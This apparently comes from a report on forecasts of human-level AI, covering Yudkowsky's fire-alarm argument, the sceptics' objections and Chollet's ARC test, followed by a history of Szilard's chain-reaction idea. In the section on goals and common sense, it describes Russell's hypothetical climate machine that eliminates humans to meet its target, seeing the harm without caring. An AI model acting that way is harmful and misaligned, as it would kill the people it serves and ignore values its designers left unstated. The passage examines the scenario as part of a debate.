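Yudkowsky argued for taking an early date seriously without relying on computing trends. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought people hesitate mostly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without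 embarrassment.

Yudkowsky argued that there would be no clear warning before AGI because even the people closest to an advance often think it distant. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky found similar misjudgements in nuclear physics. He wrote that progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else has even less chance of seeing it coming. Experts also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by their current tools, but he thought that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

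Achievements along the way would not settle the matter either, because people could always argue about what they showed. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers learned less about progress in AI than about how easy chess was for a machine.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that AI scores on a test of ambiguous pronouns, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%. This forecast seems to have held, since GPT-2's record in February 2019 still fell short of 80%. But Yudkowsky was more struck by the silence, because he thought that people who could say what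 would be impossible in ten years should have easily found examples for the next two.

A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and however many rolls have failed, the expected wait is still 20, even just before the 1 appears. An expert who says every year that AGI is 20 years away could therefore be reasoning well and still be taken by surprise.

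The analogy also shows the limits of Yudkowsky's argument. The chance of rolling a 1 within ten rolls is 40% with a 20-sided die but only 5% with a 200-sided die, and in both cases the roll before the 1 gives no warning. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that no alarm will sound before human-level AI arrives, but they don't establish how likely it is to arrive soon.

His historical examples have the same limit. If experts are as likely to call an advance decades away when it is five years off as when it is fifty years off, their saying so is no evidence either way, and a listener should keep his earlier estimate. Yudkowsky accepted this. He pointed out that people had also called flight decades away when it really was, and said that he was not calling AGI imminent and did not belong to Kurzweil's camp. He expected that after the next breakthrough, researchers would still not know how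 many more they needed.

The essay therefore supports spreading probability over a wide range of dates, including the next few years. It counts equally against certainty that AGI was fifty years away and Kurzweil's confidence in 2029.

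## The sceptics' view: far off, or wrongly conceived

Most sceptics questioned the reasoning behind the forecasts as well as the dates. Mitchell and Marcus argued that the AI systems of 2019 did not understand what they were doing, so their successes were poor evidence that human-level AI was near. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued that the field was measuring skill and mistaking it for intelligence. Brooks thought people misjudged progress because they expected a machine with one ability to have the others that a person with that ability would have. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, denied that "smarter than humans" had a clear meaning.

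### Learning without understanding

*Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, recounts the book's story of a graduate student who trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. The network seemed to work, but when he looked more closely, he found that it was picking out pictures with blurred backgrounds. The nature photographs in the training set typically had an animal in focus and the scenery out of focus, so a blurred background was a good sign of an animal.

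Training adjusts a network until its labels are right, regardless of whether it detects animals or blur. An ordinary test may not reveal which it detects. Suppose 95% of the animal photographs had blurred backgrounds and 95% of the others had sharp ones. A network that used only the background would score 95% on new photographs from the same source, but 5% on a set with the pattern reversed. BERT's reliance on the word "not" was the same kind of mistake.

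Mitchell thought such mistakes were common in AI. Machines could not yet generalise, understand cause and effect, or carry knowledge from one situation to another, all of which people begin to do in infancy. AI researchers have a saying that "easy things are hard". Computers had beaten the champions at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but still had trouble telling whether a photograph included an animal. She concluded that machines would not reach human level without common sense, much of which is unconscious in people. She also predicted that they would not master speech recognition until they understood what speakers meant, though she admitted she had been wrong before.

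She gave an example with higher stakes in a later interview, *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). A self-driving car might mistake a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. Human drivers make mistakes too, but people know roughly what mistakes to expect and have built roads and rules around them. Mitchell said she would be more impressed by AI if it failed in more human ways, because she would then have a better idea of when to trust it.

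Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI* in September 2019. They too thought that deep learning was not enough, and they wanted researchers to change their methods. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Marcus's position as the view that robust AI must combine what a network learns from data with systematic, compositional structure. "Compositional" means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they fit together. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", because she knows what each word contributes. A network may learn to handle both sentences, but its design does not guarantee that learning the first will enable it to handle the second.

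Russell agreed with much of this, and his own list of missing breakthroughs included language and the accumulation of concepts. Marcus disagreed more sharply with Sutton, who had advised against building human knowledge into programs. Marcus wanted both structure and learning, so Sutton's examples don't refute him, but they suggest that a large enough network might learn the structure itself.

The blurred backgrounds are good evidence that a network can score highly without understanding. They are much weaker evidence about when superhuman AI would arrive, because they show what one network learned from one set of photographs, and Yudkowsky had already warned that experts judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have at the time.

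### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made a more general complaint about how the field judged its progress. Laboratories announced victories over champions at Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 as steps towards general AI. Chollet thought this confused skill with intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably call that person intelligent. A machine may have reached the same level without that ability. Researchers in the 1970s expected a champion chess program to need planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning, because people need them. Deep Blue won without most of these, so researchers learned little about human thought from its victory.

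According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill by programming in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a program that is little more than a table of video game situations, each stored with a good move. During play, the program finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and makes the corresponding move. With enough entries, it could master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data, but it could hardly cope with anything new. He believed that the deep learning systems of 2019 were closer to this program than to a human learner.

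His main example was OpenAI Five, which had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2. He called it brittle because non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. This is rather harsh, since hardly any of the teams that tried ever beat it. His better point was that OpenAI Five could play only a small fraction of the game's characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar one on the first attempt.

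Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, and the contribution of each task is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond those the system has met. More training can raise skill, in the numerator, but it also raises experience, in the denominator, so a system gains little credit for skill that its developers produced by training it on more data.

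OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of experience amount to about 394 million hours. If a professional reached the same level at Dota 2 after 10,000 hours of practice, and if hours were a fair measure of experience, the professional learned about 39,000 times more efficiently. But this crude calculation leaves out prior knowledge. A human player already knows about objects, space and opponents with goals, while OpenAI Five had to learn whatever it needed of this from the game. A fair comparison would require both to start with similar knowledge.

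To meet that condition, Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second from scratch, including its height and width. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 squares and use up to ten colours. The solver has three attempts, learns only whether each was right, and gets no credit for a nearly correct answer.

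In one of his puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one. The table shows a simplified version, made up for this report, that fits in a single row. R is a red square, B is a blue square, and each dot is an empty square.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R · · · · B | · · · · R R B |
| Example 2 | B B · · · R · | B B R · · · · |
| Test | · R R R · B · | ? |

The rule "move red towards blue until they touch" fits both examples. "Move red four squares to the right" fits only the first, because red moves three squares to the left in the second. In the test, the red shape is one square away from the blue, so it moves one square to the right, and the answer is · · R R R B ·.

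Most people would find this rule quickly because they see the red squares as a single object that keeps its shape when it moves and stops when it bumps into something. Psychologists who study infants believe that people are born with assumptions like these. Chollet built ARC on four groups of them: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He left out language, pictures of real things and anything else that people have to learn, so that a machine would gain no advantage from having been trained on more text.

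Chollet also tried to prevent systems from scoring well through practice or pre-programmed answers. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on the 400 training puzzles reveals little about the other 600, and he kept 200 of those private so that developers could not solve them in advance and program in the answers. Three people with high IQs tried the puzzles without consulting each other, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. As far as Chollet knew, no existing machine-learning method could make a serious attempt at the test.

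Chollet suggested that a successful machine might write its own programs. Researchers would first give it a small language of basic operations, such as "find the objects" or "move this until it touches that". For each puzzle, the machine would combine these operations into many short programs and keep the ones that reproduced the examples. In the puzzle above, it would discard "move red four squares to the right" after the second example. It would then have to choose among the remaining programs, and he warned that the simplest would not always be right.

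OpenAI had already adopted a different standard. Brockman defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is a measure of skill. A company that needs a translation does not care whether the translator learned from a thousand books or a billion, and a machine that had learned every valuable skill separately would still change the world. Chollet agreed that skill is the right measure when people want a machine only for a particular task, but he thought it fails when developers cannot foresee the situations the machine will meet, as with household robots. He cited a study in which even 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by imitation.

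A forecast therefore depends on how many important situations are predictable enough for training data to cover. GPT-2 complicated the question, since it is hard to say whether its rudimentary skill at translation came from the amount of data OpenAI trained it on or from an ability to generalise beyond that data.

Chollet acknowledged that he had no evidence that success at ARC predicted success at anything else, and he called his claims for it "highly speculative". Because ARC had only 1,000 puzzles, some of which overlapped, a program might find a shortcut that required no intelligence, as Deep Blue had. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI systems have since come close to the maximum score on the original puzzles, although *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

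### Performance and competence

Brooks was more concerned with the people who watched the demonstrations. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), he objected to the way they drew conclusions. He later listed this among seven mistakes behind bad forecasts in the essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017).

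We judge a person's general competence from one performance, and this usually works. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume that she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Brooks argued that the same habit misleads us about AI, and gave the example of a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who could say this would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether anyone can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling programs of 2017 could not answer any of these questions. They lacked basic knowledge, such as what a person is or that parks are usually outdoors.

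Language makes the mistake easier. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, called words with many meanings "suitcase words". "Learn" is one of them, since learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or learning one's way around a city. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they imagine it learning as a person would. But Brooks wrote that engineers in 2017 had to prepare the data and design a new learning structure for each kind of problem. He argued that "play" misleads people in a similar way, because a good human player can adjust to a small change in a game's rules, but AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not.

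Brooks also objected to forecasts based on exponential growth, and his example of the iPod is a good counter to Kurzweil's story of the genome. An iPod costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes of music in 2003, and that capacity doubled every year to reach 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year held 256. Few customers wanted to pay for more storage once a device could hold their whole music collection. Brooks also thought AI might not have been growing exponentially at all. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, nobody had foreseen its success, and no law determined when the next success would come.

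In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly recounts asking many experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. He found none, although the resources going into AI clearly were growing that way. When he put this to Kurzweil, Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time, and that each level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Since both were growing exponentially, AI could keep gaining levels at a steady rate, and he thought it was not many levels from human ability. This answer is coherent, but it means his date of 2029 depends on how many levels remain, which nobody had a way to count.

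Brooks's view that AI advances through isolated successes also limits his own predictions, because if no law determines when the next success will come, it could come early or late. He accepted that there might be more of them. He also agreed with the futurist Roy Amara that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and thought this probably applied to AI.

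Brooks's point about deployment is stronger. In 1987 a team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, yet thirty years later self-driving cars were not in general use. Factories still ran on control systems introduced in 1968, and changing one could take consultants and electricians weeks. Brooks therefore expected decades to pass between a successful demonstration and widespread use. Such a delay would affect when AI transformed the economy, but it does not rule out an early date for the first human-level system, which could run in a single laboratory.

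The difference between performance and competence also applies to failures. If a machine's success at one task does not show that it has the other abilities a person who succeeded would have, then a strange failure does not show that it lacks them. A child's failure to recognise a dog would raise worries about the child's general development, but the same failure in a network reveals much less about what else it can do.

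### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

If Kelly's objection is right, it is pointless to ask when superhuman AI will arrive. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he argues that people imagine intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, geniuses near the top and future machines above them. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, a blue whale and an octopus. No scientist can do it, because there are many kinds of thinking and each animal has its own mixture of them. Nobody would call a squirrel a genius, although it can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

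Kelly thinks the same is true of machines. A calculator is already far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine stores billions of pages. He expects engineers to build many more minds that are better than ours in some ways and worse in others, and he suggests thinking of them as aliens rather than superiors.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If there are ten kinds of thinking, and a machine has an even chance of beating a person at each, independently of the others, its chance of beating the person at all ten is 1 in 1,024. So if "smarter" means better at everything, hardly any two different minds can be ranked.

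Russell replied that a machine could still exceed people in every ability that matters, but that his argument did not depend on this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. Some combinations of abilities give one species power over another even if the weaker species is better at something.

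This reply succeeds against Kelly's strongest claim. We often compare things that vary in many ways, as when we call one person fitter than another although the second can swim further. Chollet uses the same analogy but adds that nobody is fit for every environment. Human bodies are highly adaptable on Earth but would be useless on Venus. He thinks minds are similarly limited. People pack flat shapes together easily but cannot handle four-dimensional ones. They are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

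He concluded that absolute general intelligence makes no sense as a goal, but that we can compare a machine with a person over a range of tasks that both can learn. A more recent philosophical paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also denies that intelligence reduces to a single quantity, but keeps the term "general intelligence" for the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, which is close to what Russell meant.

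Kelly had other arguments that the chimpanzee example does not answer. One is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. This is likely, but a superhuman machine only needs to outperform people, who are also generalists. Kelly also asked why human intelligence could not already be near the maximum. Chollet shared many of Kelly's doubts but saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper limit.

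Kelly's best remaining point is that no machine could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, because somebody has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take time. This would slow what a superhuman machine could achieve once it existed, but would not delay its arrival. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to the essay, found Kelly's case unconvincing and considered superhuman AI quite possible "within our lifetimes".

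### Whether intelligence comes apart from goals and common sense

Mitchell doubted the idea of superintelligence for a different reason. In an article and in *Human Compatible*, Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that controls the climate. Asked to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, it decides that the best solution is to eliminate humans. In her *New York Times* article *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell objected that such a machine would have more general wisdom than any human and yet lack common sense.

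In her view, nobody can build that combination, because human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Emotions, desires and a sense of self are parts of it, and even our irrational biases may be what makes us generally intelligent social beings. A machine with general intelligence would therefore have to develop its goals together with its other qualities, by living in human society. In the process it would acquire social judgement, which would restrain it. Mitchell believed this argument but acknowledged that she could not prove it.

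If she was right, forecasters could not simply add a computer's strengths to a person's. Russell had done so when he imagined a machine with a person's grasp of language and a computer's reading speed. Mitchell answered by citing her mentor, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Our neurons perform elaborate calculations all the time, but we cannot use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. In the same way, a thinking computer's circuits might do fast arithmetic that it could not use in its thinking.

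Hofstadter's comparison is clever, but the problem is easy to get round. People who cannot add quickly use a calculator, and a thinking computer could use one too, without having to press keys or reach into its own circuits. Reading is a harder case, because a machine has to understand a book to learn much from it, and understanding might be slow.

Brooks also thought it absurd that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to see the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the program might see the harm perfectly well, but nothing in its goals would make it treat the harm as a problem. If the best plan for achieving a machine's goals harms people, whoever set the goals left out something people value. To show that ability and goals are separate, he pointed out that improving a self-driving car does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

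Mitchell and Russell were partly arguing about different things. She made a good case that a machine could not act intelligently among people without knowing what they care about. Russell could accept this, since his machine might know and still not care. To refute him, she needed to show that a machine could not learn human values without adopting them. She thought it would adopt them because it would learn them by growing up among us, as children do. But a machine might also learn about human values without adopting them, as an anthropologist can study a foreign religion without converting to it.

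In 2021 Harris suggested to Mitchell that Russell's worry was about King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his family as a result. A powerful machine might find a solution that satisfies its instructions but has disastrous effects nobody foresaw. Mitchell said she had not seen that subtlety in Russell's argument but thought it a good counter-argument. She compared the problem to Bitcoin, whose brilliant inventors may not have foreseen how much energy it would use. She still thought that giving autonomy to machines with no intelligence at all was more dangerous.

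If she is right that a machine must grow up in society to become generally intelligent, faster chips may not shorten that process by much, and developers might wait years to find out whether a design works. This would lengthen every timeline. But it would delay only the first such machine, since developers could then copy its program.

### "Not soon" and "never"

The best-known suggestion that superhuman AI might never arrive came in September 2016 from the AI100 study, based at Stanford University. AI100's *Overview* contrasts real AI with films and says there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This means both that such robots are not coming soon and that they will probably never come. The study looked only at life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which gives it some authority on the first claim and very little on the second. GeekWire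 reported only the first, and told readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising for at least the next 15 years.

Russell focused on the second. He believed this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that there would never be a cure for cancer and that they had always known this. Since the report offered no argument, he suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks, though he found it odd to defend a field by saying it would fail.

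He was right that the claim had no support, but he made it sound firmer than it was by leaving out "probably". It is also doubtful that all seventeen AI100 authors believed it. One of them, Brooks, wrote a year later that "of course" AGI was possible in principle, or he would never have gone into the field. He added that humans might not be clever enough to build it. AI100 was not pessimistic about AI in general, since it expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon.

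Most of the other sceptics also meant "not soon". A viewpoint in Communications of the ACM accepted that superintelligent machines were logically possible, but put their probability as "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". It also described progress in AI as coming in irregular and often unexpected spurts, which makes it harder to be so sure about the foreseeable future. Chollet thought people might one day build machines more intelligent than themselves, but gave no date. Kelly also gave no date and came closest to "never", though he fully expected machines that could solve problems people cannot and only refused to call them superhuman.

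Brooks was the most willing to commit to dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, meant "to slow down those expectations", as Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also predicted that no robot would understand its own existence, or understand people as a six-year-old does, in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050 for the purposes of the list. These dates make his scepticism much easier to test than a general statement that AGI is far away, and Brooks was still scoring the list in January 2026.

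Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever created it, would take "many decades, if not centuries". Russell's estimate of eighty years for superhuman AI falls within her range for general AI. They differed more about the near future. Russell thought a few breakthroughs could bring the date forward without warning, whereas Mitchell's estimate implies that human-level AI was very unlikely in the 2020s or 2030s.

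## From Rutherford's "moonshine" to the chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

Russell often told a short version of the story, in which Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction sixteen hours after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power. But Szilard knew of no material in which the reaction would work, and nine years passed before anyone built a reactor.

### What Rutherford said in Leicester

Rutherford had discovered that nearly all of an atom's mass sits in a tiny, positively charged nucleus. In 1919 he turned nitrogen into oxygen by firing alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, into it. Occasionally a nitrogen nucleus absorbed one and ejected a proton. He reviewed this line of work on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting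 power from changing one element into another were "the merest moonshine".

The figures supported him. His Cambridge colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium the year before by firing protons at it. At Leicester they described a machine that gave each proton up to 700,000 electronvolts of energy. A lithium nucleus hit by a proton breaks into two alpha particles and releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 25 times what the proton carried. To break even, the experimenters needed about one proton in 25 to cause a reaction. Fewer than one in a million did, so they would have got back less than about 0.0025% of the energy they put in. Reactions were rare because a nucleus is a very small target, its charge repels the proton, and most protons lose their energy to the surrounding electrons first.

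Rutherford drew this distinction himself, according to the *Times* report that the physics blog Backreaction quotes in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). He said that a reaction might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Backreaction compares the method to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As Europhysics News (2011) points out, the remark is true of single reactions and fails only for a chain reaction.

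Shorter reports dropped the words "in this way". A cable sent from London the same day, which the New Zealand newspaper Ashburton Guardian printed as *Splitting the Atom* (1933), said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford also made broader denials. A 1939 biography quotes him as saying that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and probably never would. His experiments justified the claim that they could not yet do so, but not the prediction that they probably never would.

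### Whether he meant it

The historian of science John Jenkin argues that Rutherford did not believe his own denials. In the passage Backreaction quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew there might be ways to release nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and played down the prospect to postpone a devastating weapon and a new war.

Rutherford took nuclear energy seriously. When he revised his textbook on radioactivity in 1930, he added a discussion of how the mass of a nucleus relates to its energy. In Leicester he expected the neutron to become a very powerful tool for research. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace.

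But he may just have been irritated by the newspapers. Cockcroft and Walton had appeared on the front page of the popular paper *Reynolds's*, as New Zealand Geographic recounts in *The importance of being Ernest*, and their results had encouraged much speculation about limitless power. The British Association's meeting was the main occasion on which British scientists reached the press. It was as good a place to correct the speculation as to mislead the public, so the setting does not help to decide between the two explanations. Rutherford could also have feared atomic energy and still honestly believed that nobody knew how to obtain it, which was true in September 1933.

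### Szilard's idea

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, after keeping two packed suitcases in his room in case he had to flee the Nazis. In London he helped find posts for other refugee scholars, but had none himself and was thinking of moving into biology. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he read Rutherford's remark in the newspapers and pondered it as he walked about London. He stopped at a red light on Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element which emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one could sustain a chain reaction.

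The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it and even a slow neutron can get in. This removes one of the difficulties with protons, but an experimenter who had to produce a neutron for every reaction would still use far more energy than the reactions released. Szilard's solution was to let each reaction supply the neutrons for the next. The experimenter supplies only the first neutron, which splits a nucleus and frees two more. Those two split two more nuclei and free four, and so on.

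Szilard saw that this would require a large enough mass of the element. Some neutrons escape through the surface, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another nucleus. After *n* generations, one neutron has become *k*^*n*. After 100 generations, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out if *k* is 0.9, but will have become nearly 14 million if *k* is 1.1. A larger lump has less surface in proportion to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape and *k* rises. The mass at which *k* reaches 1 is the critical mass.

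The reaction can be violent because the number of nuclei split can double in each generation. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that later proved suitable, contains about 2.56 × 10^24 atoms. Starting with one nucleus, 81 generations of doubling would split a total of 2^81 − 1, or about 2.42 × 10^24, which is about 94% of the atoms. In a bomb, each generation takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second, and the last ten release 99.9% of the energy. A kilogram that split completely would release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Real bombs release much less per kilogram because some neutrons escape and the uranium blows itself apart before most of it has split.

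### The sixteen hours

The sixteen-hour interval between Rutherford's talk and Szilard's idea cannot be confirmed, because neither has a known time. *Nature* gives the date of the talk but not the hour. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard gave no exact date for his idea, saying only that he was in London about the time of the September meeting. His widow and a co-editor compiled *Reminiscences* from tapes he had recorded around 1960, more than 25 years later.

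Szilard told the story twice, according to the historian Lisa Jardine in *A Point of View*. In one version he had the idea as soon as he read *The Times*, which points to 12 September. In the other he worried about the problem for weeks, in his hotel room and on long walks, and found the answer in early October. Jardine finds the second version more plausible, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him from attending Rutherford's lecture, but she admits that this is surmise. The cold makes a walk the next morning less likely but doesn't rule it out.

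Popular accounts add details that Szilard did not supply. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him crossing the road on 12 September after attending the lecture, although he said he had read about it in the newspapers. Accounts also differ on where he crossed. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* places the crossing at Russell Square, while UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* names the corner of High Holborn but says the exact spot is unknown.

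Szilard may therefore have had the idea within a day of the speech or about three weeks after it. The first firm date is 12 March 1934, when he began filing patent applications. The interval between the speech and the idea could have been sixteen hours, but nobody can confirm that, and a historian who has compared the two versions thinks it was probably longer.

### Five years without a suitable element

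At first, Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction or how to find it. He became more hopeful early in 1934, when Frédéric Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie announced that they had made ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them. Their discovery gave him a way to investigate how nuclei changed.

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron it could split into. The difference would be released as energy, so he reasonably inferred that a passing neutron might be enough to trigger the split. The physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. The fragments in fact outweigh the beryllium nucleus by about 0.02%, so splitting it uses up energy.

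Szilard described the laws of a chain reaction, including the critical size, in his patent applications of 1934. One of them named uranium and thorium among the elements that might release energy by breaking up. He wanted to keep the chain reaction secret because he believed it could cause violent explosions. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. An inventor could keep a British patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard assigned his chain reaction patent to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. The patent remained secret until 1949.

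Szilard's patent was less practical than Jardine's account suggests. Jardine says that it clearly described chain reactions that would create explosions, but Szilard had no fuel for them, and the version that the Admiralty kept secret relied on particles made of several neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's finding that parts of the patent were scientifically wrong. Szilard had also mentioned uranium, because he thought its natural emission of alpha particles showed that it might break up in the way he wanted. This was a poor reason, since many elements that emit alpha particles cannot sustain a chain reaction.

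Other physicists were not interested. Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard then proposed to test all ninety-two known elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for the £2,000 he thought this would cost. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

The search might well have succeeded, since uranium was on the list. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already bombarding uranium with neutrons and splitting some of its nuclei without realising it. The group thought the products were new elements heavier than uranium, and other leading laboratories spent years studying these supposed elements.

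In the summer of 1934 Szilard borrowed radium from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. He and T. A. Chalmers, a young physicist there, showed that the radium's gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation, knocked neutrons out of beryllium. This did not produce a chain reaction, because the radium had to keep supplying the gamma rays, but it gave Szilard a source of slow neutrons. The work also established his reputation as a nuclear physicist at Oxford, which offered him a fellowship.

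Indium was Szilard's last hope. When bombarded with neutrons, it produced more kinds of radioactivity than its known isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) seemed to explain, so he suspected that neutrons were splitting it. Two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, showed that they were not. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

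### From fission to the first reactor

That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Szilard heard the news in January from his friend Eugene Wigner at Princeton and saw at once that the fragments should emit neutrons.

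His reasoning depends on heavy nuclei needing more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36, the heaviest stable forms of both have 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 in all, so the fragments start with 12 too many. They turn some of the surplus into protons through radioactive decay, but they might also release a few neutrons immediately, and Szilard's chain reaction needed an average of more than one per fission. On 26 January 1939 he sent the Admiralty a telegram asking it to keep the patent after all.

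Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had thought of the same possibility but considered it remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as though the chain reaction would work.

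Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium for the experiment. He put the radium in a block of beryllium, which then emitted slow neutrons, and placed uranium nearby. Walter Zinn, a physicist at Columbia, had built a detector for fast neutrons. Since the beryllium supplied only slow ones, any fast neutrons had to come from fission. Szilard and Zinn ran the experiment on the afternoon of 3 March 1939 and detected fast neutrons.

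Szilard wanted to hide the result from Germany. Fermi favoured publication but agreed to accept the majority's decision. Then Joliot's group in Paris reported the same discovery in *Nature* on 18 March, and Fermi insisted that secrecy no longer made sense. The Columbia papers appeared in April.

The fast neutrons showed that a chain reaction might be possible, but physicists still had to work out how to produce one. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split the rare uranium-235. A reactor that uses natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material with light nuclei that slows neutrons through collisions, preferably without absorbing them.

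Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson first tried water. They found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek pointed out that they were wrong, because the water absorbed neutrons too, and if they used less water, the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. He recommended helium, which Fermi found so impractical that he later called it "Placzek's helium". Szilard took the criticism seriously, and his calculations in July showed that graphite, a form of carbon, was very promising.

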